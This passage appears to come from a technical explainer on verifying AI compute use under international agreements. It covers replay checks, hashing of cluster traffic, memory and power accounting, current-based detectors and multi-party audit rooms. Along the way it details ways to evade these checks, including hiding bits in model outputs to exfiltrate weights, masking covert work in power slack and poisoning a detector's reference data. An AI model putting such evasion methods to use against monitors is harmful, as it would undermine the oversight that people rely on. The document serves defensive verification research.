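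Sampling is less efficient for such a run than for inference, because there are fewer segments to choose from and each takes more compute to replay. If a run has 1,000 segments and ten are false, the verifier must replay about 260, more than a quarter of the run, for a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. With 100,000 segments and the same share of false ones, about 300 replays would be enough, or 0.3% of the run.

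Shorter segments require more checkpoints. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a checkpoint that stores each weight and the optimiser's two running averages for that weight takes about 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per value. Saving 1,000 checkpoints would take 1.2 petabytes, and 100,000 would take 120 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could instead save widely spaced checkpoints, then re-run a selected segment on its own machines and save more closely spaced checkpoints within it. The verifier would then need to replay only a short part of that segment.

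The verifier's hardware is another obstacle. If the original run took 90 days on 1,000 chips and is divided into 1,000 equal segments, re-running one segment would take about two hours on the same cluster or nine days on ten chips. But a model trained on 1,000 chips may not fit on ten, and splitting it differently across chips changes the order in which numbers are added. How much tolerance this change requires is unknown at this scale, and Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

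In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so the prover cannot hash that data in advance to obtain the seed. The safeguard that Choi and colleagues built into the data order therefore does not apply. A verifier could still replay segments from recorded data, but would also have to check that the model at that stage of the run had generated it.

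## What does a successful replay leave unproved when the parties distrust each other?

Suppose a state inspects a rival's data centre. The owner declares that all 1,000 of its GPUs were used to answer customers' questions that day, commits to the records, and passes every replay. The inspectors now have good evidence that the declared model, questions and settings produce the declared answers. But if 600 GPUs were enough to answer those questions, the other 400 may have been used to train a forbidden model, which the replays would not have detected.

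The owner's declaration contains three claims:

- the declared computation gives the declared result;
- the declared machines ran it at the declared time;
- those machines ran nothing else.

A replay tests only whether the computation gives the result. This is often enough for a customer, but an agreement to limit AI development depends on all three claims.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' work in a similar way. Inspectors have to check that the declared work produced the declared models and outputs, and that these comply with the rules. They also have to check for undeclared work, by accounting for the use of every known data centre and making sure that nobody has a hidden one. Replay mainly helps them check how the declared models and outputs were produced.

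### Faithful records and unique records

A replay directly tests whether a record is faithful, meaning that repeating the declared computation gives the declared result. It is harder to establish that the record is unique, meaning that no materially different computation could have left the same record. The verifier would have to rule out every alternative, including ones that nobody has thought of.

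More than one computation can often produce the same record, so a successful replay may not establish which one took place. For example, teacher forcing alone cannot show that the advertised model wrote the text, and matching bits cannot show whether an H100 or an H200 ran the computation.

Extra constraints can exclude some of the alternatives. Researchers have tested an agreed sampling seed and, for small training runs, a seed derived from the training data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, suggests that the verifier could also supply fresh random numbers during a run. The prover would use them to compute its activation fingerprints and so could not prepare the fingerprints in advance, though the draft reports no test of this.

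Constraints on the record don't help if the forbidden work is part of the declared program. For example, a prover could describe a program as cleaning data when it also trains a model. Every segment would replay perfectly because the program did run. Baker and colleagues say that research is still needed on tests for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution.

### Hashing everything that leaves the building

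An undeclared computation is much less useful to the prover if its results cannot leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the contents of all traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the prover must produce the matching traffic and show which declared computation it came from.

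The prover needs to know that the device does not leak the prover's secrets, so a passive optical splitter sends the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover then recomputes the hashes to check them.

The prover could also hide messages in innocent-looking traffic. To prevent this, the device overwrites the free fields in packet headers with random numbers. If either side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send a message, so each side commits to its own number before both reveal and combine them. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry information.

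The device cannot overwrite the model's answers without changing the service. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each output token if the replay tolerates rounding differences. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, this gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the prover controls all the answers. Bit-exact replay could bring the figure close to zero.

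Faked hardware failures would carry much less information. A cluster of this size would have about 96 failures a day. The prover could send 13 bits with each one by choosing which of 8,000 tokens an answer breaks off at, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day.

The design limits what a hidden job can send out, but it does not stop the job from running or restrict incoming messages. It also assumes that data cannot leave the building by another route, such as radio signals or the power line. It has not yet been validated in hardware.

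### Accounting for memory, computing time and power

The verifier can also look for hidden work inside the building. In a memory challenge, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. If the machine returns them correctly and on time, it had no room left for a hidden model.

The deadline matters because the machine could otherwise store the data on another server. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives a time of about 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds for a read from local memory and one to two microseconds for a request to another server. According to the draft, there is no known demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish the two. Filling the memory of a group of servers would also interrupt their normal work for tens of minutes.

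The verifier can also compare the total computing time the declared jobs needed with the machines' capacity. If the jobs account for 70% of it, the remaining 30% may have been idle time, time spent waiting for data, or hidden work. To tell these apart, the verifier needs to know how efficiently an honest job would have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. Cankaya's draft refers to research on such accounting that was still unpublished.

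**Electrical power** gives an independent measurement because every operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely between operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 19.5 picojoules for the most energy-intensive operation they tested on an A100 and 0.79 for the least. A prover can therefore do its declared work in a way that uses little energy, let the verifier assume that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

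The next table gives an upper limit on the hidden work the verifier cannot rule out, as a share of the work the machine could do in the declared number format. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from a replay at a known clock speed | 34% |
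| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the tested transformer layers | 7.1% |
| The GPU was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold card | 5.9% |

The first limit exceeds 100% because hidden work in 8-bit integers can run up to twice as fast as declared work in a 16-bit format. These limits are deliberately generous to the prover, but in a test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity.

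Replay makes the power reading much more informative, but only if the verifier knows the prover's clock speed, and no method of observing that speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 100%. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran, which the verifier cannot confirm with a power meter. All the measurements come from single A100s and rely on the GPU's own energy counter, whereas an inspector would need a separate meter.

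**The pattern of the electrical current** can reveal a change of activity even if total energy use looks normal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to an H200 GPU during permitted work and trained a detector to flag anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

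The detector depends on honest reference recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra false alarms that would have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recording and later run some known training to test the detector. The experiment covered one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the hidden training was not designed to evade this detector.

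### Why imperfect checks can still deter cheating

A determined state could probably defeat any one of these checks, but it also has to avoid being noticed. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell called this kind of opponent a covert adversary.

Unlike an attacker that doesn't mind discovery and can keep trying until something works, a covert adversary fails if even one attempt is detected, so every further attempt and every additional independent check adds to its risk. But the prover can build a copy of the inspection system and practise in secret, so its attempts on the real system may be much harder to detect than those in public tests. Deterrence also fails if the prover expects to gain more from one violation than it would lose from any penalty.

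### Replay inside a sealed audit room

Cankaya's draft combines these ideas into a system for rival states that do not trust each other's chips. Neither side can easily prove that a processor is free of deliberate flaws. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors can sabotage a chip without altering its visible layout. The draft therefore keeps the data inside the prover's data centre and has machines belonging to different parties check one another.

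1. Devices on the network links hash all traffic. The verifier stores the hashes, and the prover keeps the traffic along with a list of the computations it belongs to.
2. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes at random and sends its selection into the audit room through a one-way link.
3. The prover supplies the matching traffic and the settings needed for an exact replay.
4. At least three separate computer systems check the hashes, replay the computation, and test whether it complied with the rules. The prover trusts one system, the verifier another, and a third party the last.
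5. The systems compare their conclusions and release a short result only if they agree. Equipment belonging to the prover forwards this result, to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light signal, and the verifier's system checks that the forwarded copy is correct.

If the replay reveals no problem, the result can contain only the selected hashes. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement, in which a sealed instrument analyses a warhead's radiation and shows only whether the warhead passed.

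The systems must have different hardware and software, because a flaw common to all three could defeat the comparison. But a computer simple enough for a state to trust may be too slow to run a large model. The draft therefore splits each system into a small, carefully examined control computer and a fast replay machine that nobody needs to trust.

The control computer gives the replay machine the input but not the result that the prover claimed. Suppose the prover has committed to a false activation fingerprint, and its agents have tampered with the replay machine. If the machine received the claimed fingerprint, it could return a copy without running the model, and the check would pass. Without it, the machine has to calculate a fingerprint, and an honest calculation would expose the false claim when the control computer compares the two.

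Teacher forcing complicates this safeguard because the replay machine must receive the claimed tokens, and a tampered machine could return logits that favour them. The control computer should therefore compare something that the tokens do not reveal, such as an activation fingerprint. A prover might still hide the expected fingerprint in a prompt it wrote, where a tampered machine could find it, but the other parties' replay machines might expose the error.

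### Who is to blame for a mismatch?

A failed check may be due to cheating, a hardware fault or a software error. The verifier cannot treat every mismatch as a violation, because false accusations would soon destroy the agreement. But the prover has little to fear from detection if it can blame every mismatch on a fault.

The verifier should first repeat its own run to rule out a transient error. The next table explains the remaining outcomes.

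| Outcome | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The prover cannot produce data that match the hash | The prover has failed the check | Whether it lost the data or destroyed them |
| The systems in the audit room disagree with one another | At least one has a fault, or somebody has tampered with it | Which one, and who is responsible |
| The systems agree with one another but not with the prover | The record is wrong, the prover's hardware failed, or all the systems share an error | Whether the prover intended to deceive |

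More replays cannot settle the last question, because the original run is over. An error caused by a permanent defect may recur if the prover repeats the job on the same GPU, but a bit flip caused by a cosmic ray will not.

A **fault budget** is the number of unexplained mismatches that the parties will accept. Suppose tests show that hardware faults spoil one record in 100,000. If the verifier replays 3,200 records from an honest prover, there is about a 3% chance of at least one mismatch, but only about a 1 in 190,000 chance of three or more. Three mismatches would therefore justify an investigation, but they would not prove cheating, because one defective GPU can spoil many records.

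A budget of one in 100,000 would let a prover with a billion records falsify 10,000 of them. Failures of the verifier's system in the audit room need a limit too, because the verifier could cause them on purpose. Each failure blocks the expected result and can reveal one bit about the prover's secrets.

**Staged disclosure** means revealing more information only if a mismatch remains unexplained. The prover might first provide the machine's error log, then neighbouring records, and finally access to the machine. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calls for a procedure that always ends by attributing the mismatch to a technical error or to malice, but does not specify the steps. More disclosure can establish where an error arose, but it may not reveal whether somebody caused it deliberately.

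Bit-exact replay makes these investigations easier because the parties no longer have to argue about whether a difference is small enough to be rounding error. The verifier can also test particular explanations for a mismatch. Suppose the prover recorded a decode step with eight requests. If a replay with eight requests does not match but a replay with nine matches in every bit, the recorded batch size was probably wrong. The ninth request could have been undeclared work, or the logging software could have missed it because of a bug. Kimpson compares alarms from the current detector to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to further investigation but do not establish a violation.

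### Hidden data centres and unfinished equipment

These checks apply only to machines that the inspectors know about. A state could comply fully in its declared data centres and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. Baker and colleagues propose looking for hidden sites through national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. None of these methods depends on replay, and their effectiveness is uncertain.

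Cankaya's draft also requires constant monitoring at the declared sites, covering the people who enter, the network cables and any suspicious radio or sound signals, as well as occasional inspections of the optical parts. It aims to keep the cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but these figures are targets, not estimates. The prover also has to run software that repeats its results exactly, which burdens the whole software stack.

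The audit room creates a new risk to the prover's secrets because it brings model weights and customer data together with programmable machines the prover doesn't control. According to the draft, even a leak of a few bits could matter. A separate room in every data centre would keep the data on site but create more places where a leak could occur. A shared room would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its data there.

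Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Researchers have built a network device that removes hidden signals from packet headers and timing, but it used a reprogrammable switch, and a treaty would probably need one with fixed circuits. The draft does not settle how to install the network devices securely or how to supply the audit room with power without creating another way for information to leak. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they work only if somebody involved in the violation is willing to report it or unable to lie convincingly.
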